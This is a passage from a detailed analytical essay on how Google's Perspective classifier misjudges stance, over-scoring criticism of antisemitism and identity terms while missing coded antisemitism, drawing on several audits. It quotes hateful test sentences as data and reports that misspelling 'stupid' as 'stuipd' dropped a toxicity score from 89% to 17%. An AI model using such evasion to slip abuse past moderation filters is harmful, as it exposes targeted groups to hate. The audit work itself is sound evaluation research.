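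The German scores also had a strange distribution. Perspective returns numbers with many decimal places, so two different texts should hardly ever get exactly the same score. But among tweets from German-speaking countries, a handful of values made up more than 10% of all scores. Nogara and colleagues tested whether umlauts or particular words were responsible and found no sign of it. In *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google’s AI Tool*, an article from an institute that took part in the research, Lee writes that the cause is still unknown. The researchers scored those tweets in September 2022, the month in which Mihaljević and Steffen presented their study, so the same fault very likely affected the antisemitism corpus.

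The practical effect is large. Nogara and colleagues simulated a site that removes every tweet above a threshold, and compared the German originals with their English translations. Across the range of thresholds, the median increase was about 430%, which they summarise as four times more tweets removed. At 0.7 it was ten times more. (Lee attaches the fourfold figure to the default threshold, which understates the problem.)

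So the scores in the antisemitism corpus were probably too high, and a threshold of 0.7 is stricter for a German newspaper than for an English one. The share of critics who would have been flagged at that threshold can't be used to predict what would happen in English. Whatever the cause, readers of the German newspaper would still not see those critics' comments.

Inflated German scores would not by themselves explain why critics scored higher than antisemites, because both groups wrote in German. Suppose an antisemitic post should score 0.5 and a critical one 0.4. If the classifier adds 0.1 to every German post, they get 0.6 and 0.5, and the antisemitic post is still ahead. It would also stay ahead if the distortion were uneven, as long as higher original scores still led to higher final scores. To reverse the order, the distortion would have to raise the critical post's score more than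 the antisemitic post's, by more than the antisemitic post's original lead.

Nogara and colleagues found that the gap between the German and English scores grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9, but this is weak evidence of such unevenness. Most of the English scores were close to zero, so subtracting them from the German scores leaves nearly the same numbers, which largely explains the correlation. Inflation that grows with the score would also widen the distance between critics and antisemites without changing which group scored higher, so it could have made a small lead look bigger. The recurring exact values would tend to make a lead look smaller, since scores that land on the same few numbers regardless of content blur the difference between any two groups.

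The fault could still have created the inversion if it inflated short texts more than long ones, because it would then have raised the scores of Twitter's critics more than those of Telegram's antisemites. Nogara and colleagues do not report a test for length. They also looked only at the toxicity attribute, so identity attack scores may not have been inflated as much, or at all. The available evidence casts doubt on the level of every score in the corpus but gives little reason to think that the German fault reversed the ranking.

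### Pairs that differ only in stance

Reanalysis of the German posts cannot fully separate the effect of stance from the effects of platform, form and tone, because the corpus contains too few politely worded antisemitic tweets and hardly any Telegram posts critical of antisemitism. An experiment can separate these effects by comparing pairs of texts that differ only in stance.

AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports a different kind of paired test, in which Perspective scored 198 phrases in English, French and German that varied the description of the author. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence beginning "As a French man" scored 3%. Only the description of the author changed, so differences between platforms or angry users cannot explain the gap.

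*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) is the closest model for a test of stance. Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur against a woman, but one uses it and the other condemns it. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. This is much harsher than ordinary accuracy, because a classifier that flags every sentence containing a slur gets half the sentences in those 72 pairs right but none of the pairs. The best of the five simple classifiers they trained got 93% of the sentences right but only 82% of the pairs.

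Good pairs are hard to write. Yadav and Bhardwaj's leading example contrasts "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" with "She was called [slur]", which they count as misogynistic. But the second sentence could equally be a neutral report or a complaint. A language model they used to check the labels marked two templates as borderline for this reason. They also warn that sentences built from 40 templates can't show how a classifier will perform on real posts.

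A version for antisemitism could start with sentences such as these:

| Affirmative | Critical |
|---|---|
| Jews caused the pandemic. | Jews did not cause the pandemic. |
| The Holocaust did not happen. | The Holocaust did happen. |

The critic writes "not" in one pair and the denier writes it in the other. A classifier that only reacts to negation would score the critic lower in one pair and the antisemite lower in the other, and the effect would cancel out across many such pairs. Researchers have written similar contrasts by hand for other targeted groups.

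The pairs would then vary to test each rival explanation. Each pair would have a polite and a rude version, with the same insults on both sides. It would also appear with "Jews" and with "globalists", in German and in English, and as a single sentence and inside a message of Telegram length. If the critics scored higher only in the rude versions, tone would be the explanation. If they scored higher only when they named Jews and the antisemites used code words, the explanation would be vocabulary. Some pairs should come from real posts, edited to flip the writer's attitude and change little else, to guard against results that hold only for tidy invented sentences.

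The test subtracts the critical text's score from the affirmative text's score in each pair. The result should nearly always be positive. If it is positive only about half the time, the classifier is stance-blind, and if it is mostly negative, the inversion is real. About 200 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a moderate inversion, in which the antisemitic text scores higher only 40% of the time. Scoring a few hundred sentences is quick, but anyone who wants to test Perspective has to do it by 31 December 2026.

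## A second test on 57,000 comments in three languages

Mihaljević and Steffen could not separate stance from platform in the German corpus. With Milena Pustet, also of HTW Berlin, they soon ran Perspective on 57,021 comments in English, French and German, nearly 16 times as many texts as before. This time the antisemitic comments and the others came from the same kind of comment section. Chapelan, Ascone and colleagues published the first results in *Decoding Antisemitism* (2023), and *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?* (2024) gave a fuller analysis.

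### How the comments were chosen and labelled

The comments come from Decoding Antisemitism, a project at the Technical University of Berlin. As Vincent explains in *Discussion Trees on Social Media* (2024), the team picked news events that seemed likely to provoke antisemitism, such as the escalation of the Arab-Israeli conflict in May 2021, and downloaded the comments below mainstream British, French and German media reports about them. The team did not search for keywords, so a comment did not have to mention Jews to be included. Of the 46,931 Facebook comments that Vincent analysed, only 6,384 explicitly mentioned Jews, Israel or anything related.

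These threads complement the conspiracy channels of the first study. But Ascone, Placzynta and Vincent point out in *Counter narratives against antisemitic hate speech* (2023) that human or automatic moderators had already screened the comments. They had presumably removed the crudest abuse, so the remaining sample contained a higher share of hints and irony and was harder for a toxicity classifier.

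The annotators followed a guidebook with about 175 categories, which *Decoding Antisemitism* (Becker, Ascone and colleagues, 2024) describes as an expanded version of the IHRA definition. It is meant to separate antisemitism from legitimate criticism of Israel, but some people will disagree with where it draws the line. For example, the project treats the claim that Israel is an apartheid state as antisemitic. Anyone who disagrees will think Perspective was right to give some of these comments low scores. When a comment allowed more than one reading, the annotators chose the one that was not antisemitic, so some comments labelled not antisemitic may be hostile to Jews.

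Unlike the German study, the new project had separate main labels for antisemitic comments and comments criticising antisemitism. The main labels were antisemitic, not antisemitic and counter-speech, with further labels for comments that were unclear or antisemitic only in context. The Perspective test used 3,491 comments labelled antisemitic and 53,530 labelled not antisemitic.

It isn't quite clear how they handled counter-speech. They write that they kept only comments "clearly" labelled antisemitic or not antisemitic, which, taken literally, excludes counter-speech. But the only exclusion they spell out is contextual antisemitism, so they may have counted counter-speech as "not antisemitic". That could matter a lot, because the main result of the test depends on a group of only 7,769 comments. Ascone and colleagues found counter-speech in 4,100 of 48,251 British and French comments, and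 at that rate a corpus of 57,000 would contain nearly 5,000 such comments. Counter-speech could therefore make up much of that group or none of it.

### What Perspective missed

Three quarters of the antisemitic comments scored below 0.5 for toxicity, and the severe toxicity score was no better at detecting them. Identity attack scores were higher, but about 70% of the antisemitic comments still fell below 0.7, the bottom of Jigsaw's recommended range. A site using 0.7 as its threshold would have missed about 2,400 of the 3,491 antisemitic comments. This helps explain why the researchers then trained their own detectors.

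The true rate is probably worse, because the test left out the hardest cases, comments that are recognisable as antisemitic only in context. Vincent found that these made up 56% of the antisemitic Facebook comments. One example is the single word "who?", which in French debates about pandemic rules could hint that Jews were responsible. Perspective scores each text alone, so it would be unlikely to recognise that comment as antisemitic. If it missed all the contextual comments and caught 30% of the rest, it would find about 13% of the antisemitic comments in those threads.

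As a group, antisemitic comments scored higher than the others on all three attributes the researchers tested. But as in the German study, a classifier that reacted only to the topic would also produce this result.

### The keyword table

To see how much the topic affected the scores, the researchers checked whether each comment contained a form of "Jew" or "Israel" in its own language, then calculated the median identity attack score for each of the four resulting groups.

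| Median identity attack score | No mention of Jews or Israel | Mention of Jews or Israel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 (45,761 comments) | 0.59 (7,769 comments) | 0.43 |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 (969 comments) | 0.64 (2,522 comments) | 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.06 | |

(The differences come from the unrounded medians in Chapelan and colleagues. The later chapter gives the last one as 0.07, apparently by mistake.)

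Perspective's median score is 0.59 for comments that mention Jews or Israel but aren't antisemitic, higher than the 0.49 for antisemitic comments that mention neither. Among comments that mention Jews or Israel, the median is only 0.06 higher for antisemitic comments than for the rest, compared with a difference of 0.34 among comments that mention neither. Perspective is therefore least helpful in discussions about Jews and Israel, where moderators looking for antisemitism would most want to use it.

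Suppose this moderator reads every comment that scores above 0.5 for identity attack. They would see at least 3,885 of the 7,769 non-antisemitic comments that mention Jews or Israel. They would see at most 3,006 antisemitic comments, made up of all 2,522 that mention Jews or Israel and just under half of the other 969. So at most 44% of the flagged comments would be antisemitic, and any false alarms among the remaining 45,761 comments would lower that share. Some of the 3,885 may still deserve a flag, since a comment that isn't antisemitic can attack Muslims or anybody else.

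All four differences in the table are statistically significant, but with groups this large, even small differences can be. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which is based on how often a random comment from one group scores higher than a random comment from the other. For the comments that mention Jews or Israel, the result would be significant at their 1% level even if the antisemitic comment scored higher in only 52% of pairs. The chapter doesn't report the actual percentage, but the medians are only 0.06 apart, so it may not be far above 50%.

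Still, the antisemitic comments have the higher median in both columns, so the table does not show an inversion among comments with similar vocabulary. It does suggest how large the effect of coded language could be. With medians like these, critics who name Jews would score about 0.59, and antisemites who use codes would score about 0.49. The antisemitic comments in this corpus scored higher overall because 72% of them mentioned Jews or Israel, compared with 15% of the others.

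### Whether the words themselves raise the score

The table shows a correlation. Reports about Israel attract angry commenters, and as Chapelan and colleagues point out, a text about Jews or Israel can be abusive without being antisemitic. Perspective's scores might reflect that abuse rather than the word "Israel".

But the words do have an effect of their own. In the hashtag experiment by Mihaljević and Steffen, "#Juden" alone raised the average identity attack score by 0.20. Real hostility may well explain part of the 0.43 gap. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the posts in the experiment often had high scores to begin with, which left them less room to rise than a comment that starts at 0.15.

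Pooling the three languages is another weakness. Perspective inflates toxicity scores in German. If it also inflates identity attack scores, a high share of German comments among those that mention Jews or Israel would widen the gap. This seems unlikely to produce a difference as large as 0.43, but a separate table for each language would have settled the question.

The vocabulary of the high-scoring comments also suggests that group names raise the score. For the English part of the corpus, the researchers used a chi-squared test, which finds words that are unusually common in one set of texts compared with another. Among comments scoring above 0.7 for identity attack, "Jews", "Muslim" and "people" stood out. In the comments that annotators had labelled antisemitic, the top words were "Israel", "apartheid" and "Jews", and there were many references to Palestinians. Both lists include words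 for Jews, but much of the accusatory language typical of the antisemitic comments appears only in the second.

Switching to the toxicity score wouldn't solve the problem. The words most typical of comments with high toxicity scores, such as "kill" and "child", overlapped little with those most typical of antisemitic comments. The researchers also report that mentioning Jews or Israel had a similar effect on the toxicity and severe toxicity scores, but they give no figures.

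### Scores for single sentences

Perspective can also score each sentence of a comment separately, to help moderators find the offending part of a long text. The researchers compared these "span scores" with the score for the whole comment, but only for identity attack and only in English comments.

One commenter makes a clumsy plea for common humanity, first dismissing caste, creed and religion (0.56) and asking whether blood changes colour (0.15). The next question, "Does the Jews come from another planet?", scores 0.81. The commenter ends by saying that everyone breathes the same air (0.14) and that we are all human (0.09). The whole comment scores 0.78, so a site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag it.

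In another comment, a user tells somebody that they have no idea how many Muslims there are if they think most of them are violent would-be terrorists. That sentence scores 0.80. The next one, which says the vast majority want to live in peace, scores 0.13, and the whole comment scores 0.71. The researchers blame the word "Muslims", but the first sentence also contains "violent" and "terrorists", because the writer has to mention the stereotype to reject it. Any of these words could have raised the score.

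A third comment calls Israelis terrorists (0.74), says that it is all about land and power (0.04), and ends with "Stop evicting and killing Palestinians" (0.88). The demand to stop the killing gets a higher identity attack score than the accusation of terrorism. The researchers suspect that the word "killing" raises the score, possibly in combination with "Palestinians". The comment as a whole scores 0.86.

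According to the chapter, the overall score is neither the average nor the maximum of the sentence scores, and Jigsaw has not documented how they are related. In these three comments, however, the overall score is close to the maximum. The plea for common humanity has an average sentence score of 0.35 but an overall score of 0.78. Adding friendly sentences seems to lower the overall score very little when a comment contains a word that Perspective rates as toxic, at least in short comments like these.

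The researchers chose the examples by hand as "noteworthy" and describe their findings as exploratory. The examples show that Perspective sometimes gives high scores to comments that defend a group, but not how often or why. Replacing "Jews" with "dentists" in the question about the other planet and rescoring it would have been a simple way to measure how much that one word contributed.

### The missing score for counter-speech

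Based on these examples, the chapter calls Perspective "almost incapable" of understanding a text's stance, which goes further than the evidence. The test strengthens the case that Perspective relies heavily on topic, because it found a large keyword gap in mainstream comments and covered far more of them than the German study did. But it gives no median for critical texts as a group, so it doesn't show whether texts criticizing antisemitism score higher than antisemitic ones.

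This is a pity, because the project had 4,100 British and French comments containing counter-speech, about 25 times as many as the critical posts in the German corpus. They come from the same threads as the antisemitic comments they could be compared with. The project counted a comment as counter-speech only if it explicitly opposed an antisemitic idea, so a general plea for tolerance or a defence of Muslims would not qualify.

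These comments could also help show whether Perspective gives high scores to criticism of antisemitism itself or only to its vocabulary. Ascone (2024), in *Countering Antisemitism Online*, quotes two French replies from discussions of a protester's placard implying that Jews were responsible for the pandemic. One reply says that blaming Jews for other people's mistakes is antisemitism. The other challenges a user to explain what role Soros and Rothschild played in the crisis. Both reject the accusation, but only the first contains the word "Jews". The first should score much higher if Perspective relies on that word, whereas both should score high if it penalises criticism as such. Two replies are too few to settle this, but a few hundred of each kind would make a good test.

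Somebody would still have to read the high-scoring comments, because Ascone and colleagues found that some commenters defended Israel by disparaging another group. A high identity attack score for those comments would be correct.

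## Why classifiers learn the topic: Google's work on identity terms

Perspective's sensitivity to the names of groups was publicly known five years before the German study. In 2017, soon after the service opened, people began testing sentences on its demonstration page. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) gives the best-known example, "I am a gay black woman", which scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" was among the least toxic phrases. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tried descriptions of people with disabilities and got the highest score for "I am a woman who is deaf."

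Some of the sentences also tested stance. In Quartz's *Alphabet's hate-fighting AI doesn't understand hate yet*, "racism is bad" scores 60% and "racism is good" 35%. MIT Technology Review's *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017) reports 70% for "Hitler was an anti-Semite" and 21% for "The Holocaust never happened". Tablet's *Google's New Hate Speech Algorithm Has a Problem With Jews* (2017) reports 10% for "Jews control the banks and the media". The testers were looking for embarrassing results, so we can't estimate from these scores how often Perspective made such mistakes, but individual inversions did occur in English in its first version.

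In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the high scores to the training data, where words such as "gay" appeared far more often in toxic comments than in others. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* adds that the team had already checked the raters' labels before the complaints came in. A second audit found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic, and that those labels were correct. The training set had too few harmless comments containing these terms.

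### From a comment to a training example

Jigsaw trained Perspective on comments that people had rated. Its *Research* lists the public datasets, including about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and nearly two million from Civil Comments. Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017, according to the dataset's description by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

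Abuse is rare in ordinary discussion, so researchers have to search for it. To build a related dataset on personal attacks, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016, *Ex Machina*) first sampled Wikipedia comments at random and found that only about 1% were attacks. They then added comments that blocked users had written around the time of their blocks, of which about 17% were attacks. This is a sensible way to collect abuse, but it doesn't collect objections to abuse. Criticism of antisemitism is probably very rare in such data. Even in the British and French threads that the Berlin project chose as likely to provoke antisemitism, only about 8% of comments contained counter-speech.

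*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports that crowdworkers rated Civil Comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Nobody asked them what the writer endorsed. Stance can still affect the label, but only indirectly, through the rater's sense of whether the comment is rude. For example, a rater who understands "Jews did not cause the pandemic" will presumably call it harmless.

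Wulczyn and colleagues came closer to asking about stance, because their question about personal attacks let raters tick "Being reported or quoted", with the example "Bob said Henri sucks". But they used the answers only to decide whether a comment contained an attack, so a complaint about an insult presumably got the same label as the insult itself.

Raters of Civil Comments also didn't see the comment the writer was answering. Jigsaw's *Research* summarises a later experiment in which context changed a significant share of human judgments, but giving it to classifiers did not seem to improve them.

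Raters may also miss coded language. Only about 18 of the 54 raters considered the comment about "occultist blood suckers" toxic, which gives it an average of 0.33. Mihaljević and Steffen attribute the comment to the Wikipedia data, but it mentions Trump and the 2016 election, and Wulczyn and colleagues' Wikipedia comments end in 2015. Civil Comments is the more likely source. Most comments there had 3 to 10 raters, but some had far more, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*.

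We don't know why the other 36 or so raters didn't mark the comment as toxic. Some may not have recognised "Zionists" as a code for Jews, while others may have understood the code but not found the comment rude. Either way, training teaches the model to reproduce the average rating, so a score of 0.33 for this comment counts as correct.

The last step is to fit the model to these averages. If y is the share of raters who called a comment an attack, and q is the model's score, Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier pays a penalty of

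−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)],

which is smallest when q equals y. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as small as possible. When the model can't tell a group of comments apart, it has to give them all the same score, and the cheapest score is the group's average label. If it can't tell critics from antisemites, it will therefore do best, by its own measure, by giving both the average of the two.

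### How one word makes a comment 60% toxic

Suppose that one comment in ten is toxic, and that a certain identity term appears in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing the term is toxic:

P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term) = 0.03 × 0.1 / 0.005 = 0.6.

Out of 100,000 comments, 10,000 are toxic, and 300 of those contain the term. The term appears in 500 comments altogether, so 60% of the comments containing it are toxic. A model whose only information about a comment is that it contains the term should score it 0.6.

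These figures are close to the real ones for "gay" in the Wikipedia data. Dixon and colleagues published frequencies for thirteen terms. In their test set, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. If the same share of the training comments were toxic, the calculation gives the following results.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of comments with the term that are toxic |
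|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

Of the thirteen published terms, only "gay" appears in comments that are toxic more than half the time. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that most comments with identity terms were toxic, though Google may have been describing a larger training set. We can't do the same calculation for "Jewish" because it isn't among the published terms.

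A critic might write, "It is false that gay people are dangerous." The word "gay" alone puts the comment at about 60%, and "dangerous" probably pushes it higher. The words "it is false that" should reverse the verdict. But if they are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, a model that weighs each phrase separately will not lower the score for them. To do better, it has to learn that these words change the meaning of what follows.

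A classifier could learn to tell hostility from criticism of hostility if it had enough examples, but there are very few. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 comments, of which about 640 would contain "gay", and about 370 of those would be toxic. If one in fifty of the 640 criticised hostility to gay people, the training set would include about 13 such comments. Getting them all wrong would hardly affect the model's average penalty. Dixon and colleagues write that their neural networks can use context, but that with too little data "the model has no error signal that would require these distinctions".

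### What "not" did to the scores

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues negated nine toxic sentences from Perspective's website, and all nine still scored high. MIT Technology Review published three pairs of sentences in which adding "not" makes an acceptable sentence hateful.

| Sentence | Original | With "not" added | What should happen |
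|---|---|---|---|
| It's stupid and wrong | 89% | 83% | Large fall |
| They are stupid and ignorant with no class | 91% | 84% | Large fall |
| Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron | 80% | 65% | Large fall |
| Hitler was an anti-Semite | 70% | 53% | Rise |
| Jews are human | 72% | 64% | Rise |
| Few Muslims are a terrorist threat | 79% | 60% | Rise |

"Not" lowered the score in all twelve pairs, whether it made the sentence kinder or more hateful. The size of the effect is also fairly constant if we convert the scores to odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 65% means odds of about 1.9 to 1, so "not" roughly halved the odds for the sentence about Trump voters. In the other pairs, it multiplied the odds by between 0.4 and 0.7.

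This is roughly what we'd expect if "not" were just a word that slightly lowered the score. The model wasn't literally multiplying, since going from one "not" to four in a sentence only lowered its score from 80% to 74%. But the insults mattered far more than the negation. When Hosseini and colleagues misspelled "stupid" as "stuipd" in "It's stupid and wrong", the score fell from 89% to 17%, whereas adding "not" lowered it only to 83%.

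The three pairs in which "not" makes the sentence hateful are all inversions. They are better controlled than the comparison in the German corpus, because the two sentences in each pair differ by a single word, but there are only three pairs and a journalist picked them. The effect also can't explain much of the gap in the German Holocaust pair. Halving the odds would lower a score of 0.93 to about 0.87, still far above the 0.07 that "The Holocaust did not happen" received.

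An earlier research model was even less suited to negation because it counted short strings of characters, which the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg described to Quartz as essentially finding "good words" and "bad words". Dixon told Quartz that the neural network behind Perspective had a much greater capacity for nuance, though judging by these scores, it wasn't yet using much of that capacity.

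### How Jigsaw repaired the model

The data had too few harmless comments with identity terms, so Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, assuming that encyclopaedia text is harmless. They checked 1,000 passages and found that 99.5% were harmless. For each of the most skewed terms, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic examples down to the dataset average. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the model had learned this pattern.

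To measure the effect, they filled templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]" with about 50 identity terms, which gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total was 74.13 for the original model and 52.94 for the repaired one, a 29% drop. A control model trained with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages added got 77.72, so extra data alone didn't help. The repaired model did practically as well as the original on ordinary comments.

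(Fifty rates between 0 and 1 can't differ by a total of 74, so the researchers presumably added up the ten copies they trained of each model. In that case, a typical term's false positive rate was about 15 percentage points away from the overall rate before the repair and 11 afterwards.)

Borkan and colleagues then compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which included the repair. They used the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one, the same kind of measure that can reveal an inversion between stances. They calculated it for three combinations of texts:

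- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless texts that all mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless texts that mention the group with toxic texts that don't. A low value means false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC compares toxic texts that mention the group with harmless texts that don't. A low value means false negatives.

On the template sentences, the BPSN figure rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". A figure of 0.43 means that the first model usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without the word.

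The repair did not make the words neutral, however. Another of the paper's measures, the average equality gap, compares the scores of harmless sentences that mention a group with those of harmless sentences that don't. It is zero if mentioning the group makes no difference and 0.5 if sentences that mention it always score higher. For "gay", the repair lowered the gap only from 0.48 to 0.47. A harmless sentence with "gay" in it still outscored a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time, though it outscored fewer toxic sentences than before.

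Scores for real comments improved less than scores for templates. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 news comments. The sixth model was better for most groups on comments of under 100 characters, where the original problem was worst, but little changed across comments of all lengths. The remaining bias towards toxicity was among the strongest for comments that mentioned Jewish, Black or gay people. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even when the comments were short. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those two groups, so each term seems to need its own examples.

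It didn't work well in other languages either. In a later test by AlgorithmWatch, a sentence introducing a comment as the story of "a gay man" scored 30% in English, 5% in French and 71% in German.

Jigsaw later moved Perspective to a more capable multilingual model, but *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) still measures bias by putting identity terms into templates, now in several languages. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) tested the updated service on a new set of difficult sentences and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories.

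### Why harmless mentions don't teach a model to read criticism

In the Bayes example, 300 of the 500 comments with the identity term are toxic. Adding 2,500 harmless comments with the term lowers the toxic share to 300 of 3,000, or 10%, the same as for comments in general. The term then no longer helps predict toxicity, so "The gay choir meets on Thursday" should get a low score, as Jigsaw wanted.

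But the scores of "Gay people are dangerous" and "It is false that gay people are dangerous" both fall, because both sentences contain "gay". The bigot and the critic are both less likely to lose a comment. A passage about a choir doesn't teach the model how "it is false that" changes the meaning of the rest of a sentence, so the model distinguishes the two sentences no better than before.

Balancing the training data can still reduce an inversion caused by vocabulary. If critics of antisemitism write "Jews" and antisemites write "globalists", weakening the model's association between "Jews" and toxicity lowers only the critics' scores, so antisemitic comments may then score higher than the criticism. This would help moderators, even though the model had learned nothing about stance.

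It would also be incomplete, because critics of antisemitism use other words that the model associates with toxicity. "Racism", "Nazi" and "Holocaust" aren't names of groups of people, so a repair aimed at identity terms wouldn't cover them. Jigsaw could balance those words as well, but the model would then give them less weight in Holocaust denial too.

To learn stance, a model needs examples in which the same hateful phrase appears with opposite labels. If "Jews caused the pandemic" appears equally often in toxic training comments and in harmless ones that reject it, the phrase stops predicting the label and the model has to use the words around it. Those words must vary widely, or the model will learn that "it is false that" indicates a harmless comment and give a low score to "It is false that Jews are human." Raters also have to recognise the hatred, which most of the 54 people who read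 the comment about blood suckers apparently did not.

Borkan and colleagues' subgroup AUC could measure progress as it stands, with affirmative texts as the toxic examples and critical texts about the same group as the harmless ones. On the templates, even Perspective's first model scored 0.98 on this measure for "gay", but it only had to distinguish sentences like "I hate all gay" from ones like "I am gay". A model can do that by spotting the word "hate", which also appears in "It is wrong to hate gay people."

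## Tests with other targeted groups and other moderation services

Classifiers may mistake criticism of hatred for hatred because their training data contain so little criticism. If so, criticism of hatred towards Muslims or women should also get high scores, and other companies' classifiers should make the same mistake as Google's. Two audits looked into this, one using short sentences that the researchers wrote themselves and the other using tens of thousands of existing texts.

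### Sentences that test one ability at a time

Software engineers check programs with functional tests, which are sets of inputs with known correct outputs. Each test covers one ability, so a failure shows exactly what doesn't work. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to English hate speech classifiers, using 18 tests of hateful sentences and 11 of harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

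To decide what to test, the researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. The interviewees' most common concern was counter-speech. One complained that people quote somebody to call that person out, "but that will get picked up by the system".

HateCheck has two tests for counter-speech. One contains 173 sentences that quote a hateful statement in order to denounce it, and the other 141 denouncements that refer to the statement directly. A related test has 133 sentences that negate something hateful. The researchers ran these tests on Perspective, on a commercial service called SiftNinja, and on two versions of the language model BERT. They had trained one version on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000.

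| Share of sentences classified correctly | Example | Perspective | SiftNinja | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncements that quote hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 15.6% | 79.8% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
| Denouncements that refer to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18.4% | 79.4% | 29.1% | 29.8% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 3.8% | 96.2% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
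| All 2,563 hateful sentences | "[group] are a pest." | 89.5% | 9.0% | 75.5% | 65.5% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 261 of the 314 denouncements (83%) and all but five of the negated statements. Random guessing would have flagged about half. The researchers tested Perspective in December 2020 with a threshold of 0.5 on identity attack. A site that followed Jigsaw's advice to use at least 0.7 would have flagged fewer, but the researchers report no results for other thresholds.

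Perspective's results on other tests help explain the mistakes. It passed 84% of neutral sentences such as "I live with two [group]", so naming a group usually wasn't enough to trigger a flag. It also passed 85% of hostile remarks to individuals, such as "You make me sick." But it flagged nearly every sentence that combined a group with a hostile phrase, and a denunciation of hate usually contains both. The quotation marks in the first test didn't help. These results are what we'd expect if Jigsaw's harmless training examples had weakened the effect of identity terms without teaching the model to recognise criticism.

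HateCheck is therefore strong evidence that Perspective often wrongly flagged counter-speech. It is less clear whether the service was blind to stance. It flagged 98.6% of dehumanising statements such as "[group] are scum" and 84.4% of the denouncements that quote hate, so at this threshold it separated the two stances, but only slightly.

The published accuracies show very little about how often the hateful text in a pair scores higher than the denouncement, which is the measure that covers all thresholds. In about 15% of pairs (0.986 × 0.156), the hateful text is above 0.5 and the denouncement is below, so the hateful text certainly scores higher. In about 1% (0.014 × 0.844), it certainly scores lower. In the other 83% or so, both texts are on the same side of the threshold, and either could have scored higher. A higher threshold would solve much of the problem if most hateful statements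 scored 0.95 and most denouncements 0.55, but no threshold would solve it if they all scored about 0.9.

SiftNinja looks much better in the top three rows of the table, but only because it flagged very little. It came closer to an inversion than Perspective did, flagging 20% of the denouncements and 9% of the hateful sentences. It flagged none of the statements such as "[group] are disgusting", but 21% of the denouncements that refer to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." Vocabulary may again be the reason. SiftNinja often flagged sentences containing slurs, including more than 80% of those in which people use a slur for their own group, so denouncements that repeat a slur may account for many of its false flags.

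### How far the HateCheck results extend

HateCheck covers hatred of women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, but not Jews. Perspective's accuracy was about 80% for each of the seven groups on sentences that differed only in the group named. A completely different result for Jews would be surprising, but the English test can't rule it out.

The sentences are also artificial. They average fewer than nine words, and the researchers generated most of them by inserting different groups or slurs into 460 templates. At an average of seven or eight sentences per template, the 314 denouncements come from only about 40 templates. If Perspective handled a few of those templates badly, the accuracy figures would change a lot.

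However, the correct answers are unusually clear. The researchers kept only the 99.4% of sentences for which at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the intended label. Real counter-speech is often ambiguous, which sometimes excuses a classifier's mistakes, but ambiguity doesn't excuse mistakes on these sentences.

Jigsaw itself later commissioned versions in ten more languages. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) describes them. Native speakers adapted the sentences instead of translating them literally and chose the targeted groups separately for each language. The German version does include Jews, along with women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people and refugees.

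The detailed German results are for a different classifier, a multilingual model that the researchers trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets and tested in all ten languages. In German, it correctly classified 31.6% of the denouncements that quote hate, 34.8% of those that refer to it, and 28.6% of the negated statements. It recognised 94.3% of the dehumanising statements. These figures pool all seven groups, so they don't show how it handled criticism of antisemitism. The model had seen no labelled German tweets in this training, so its results may not apply to classifiers made for German.

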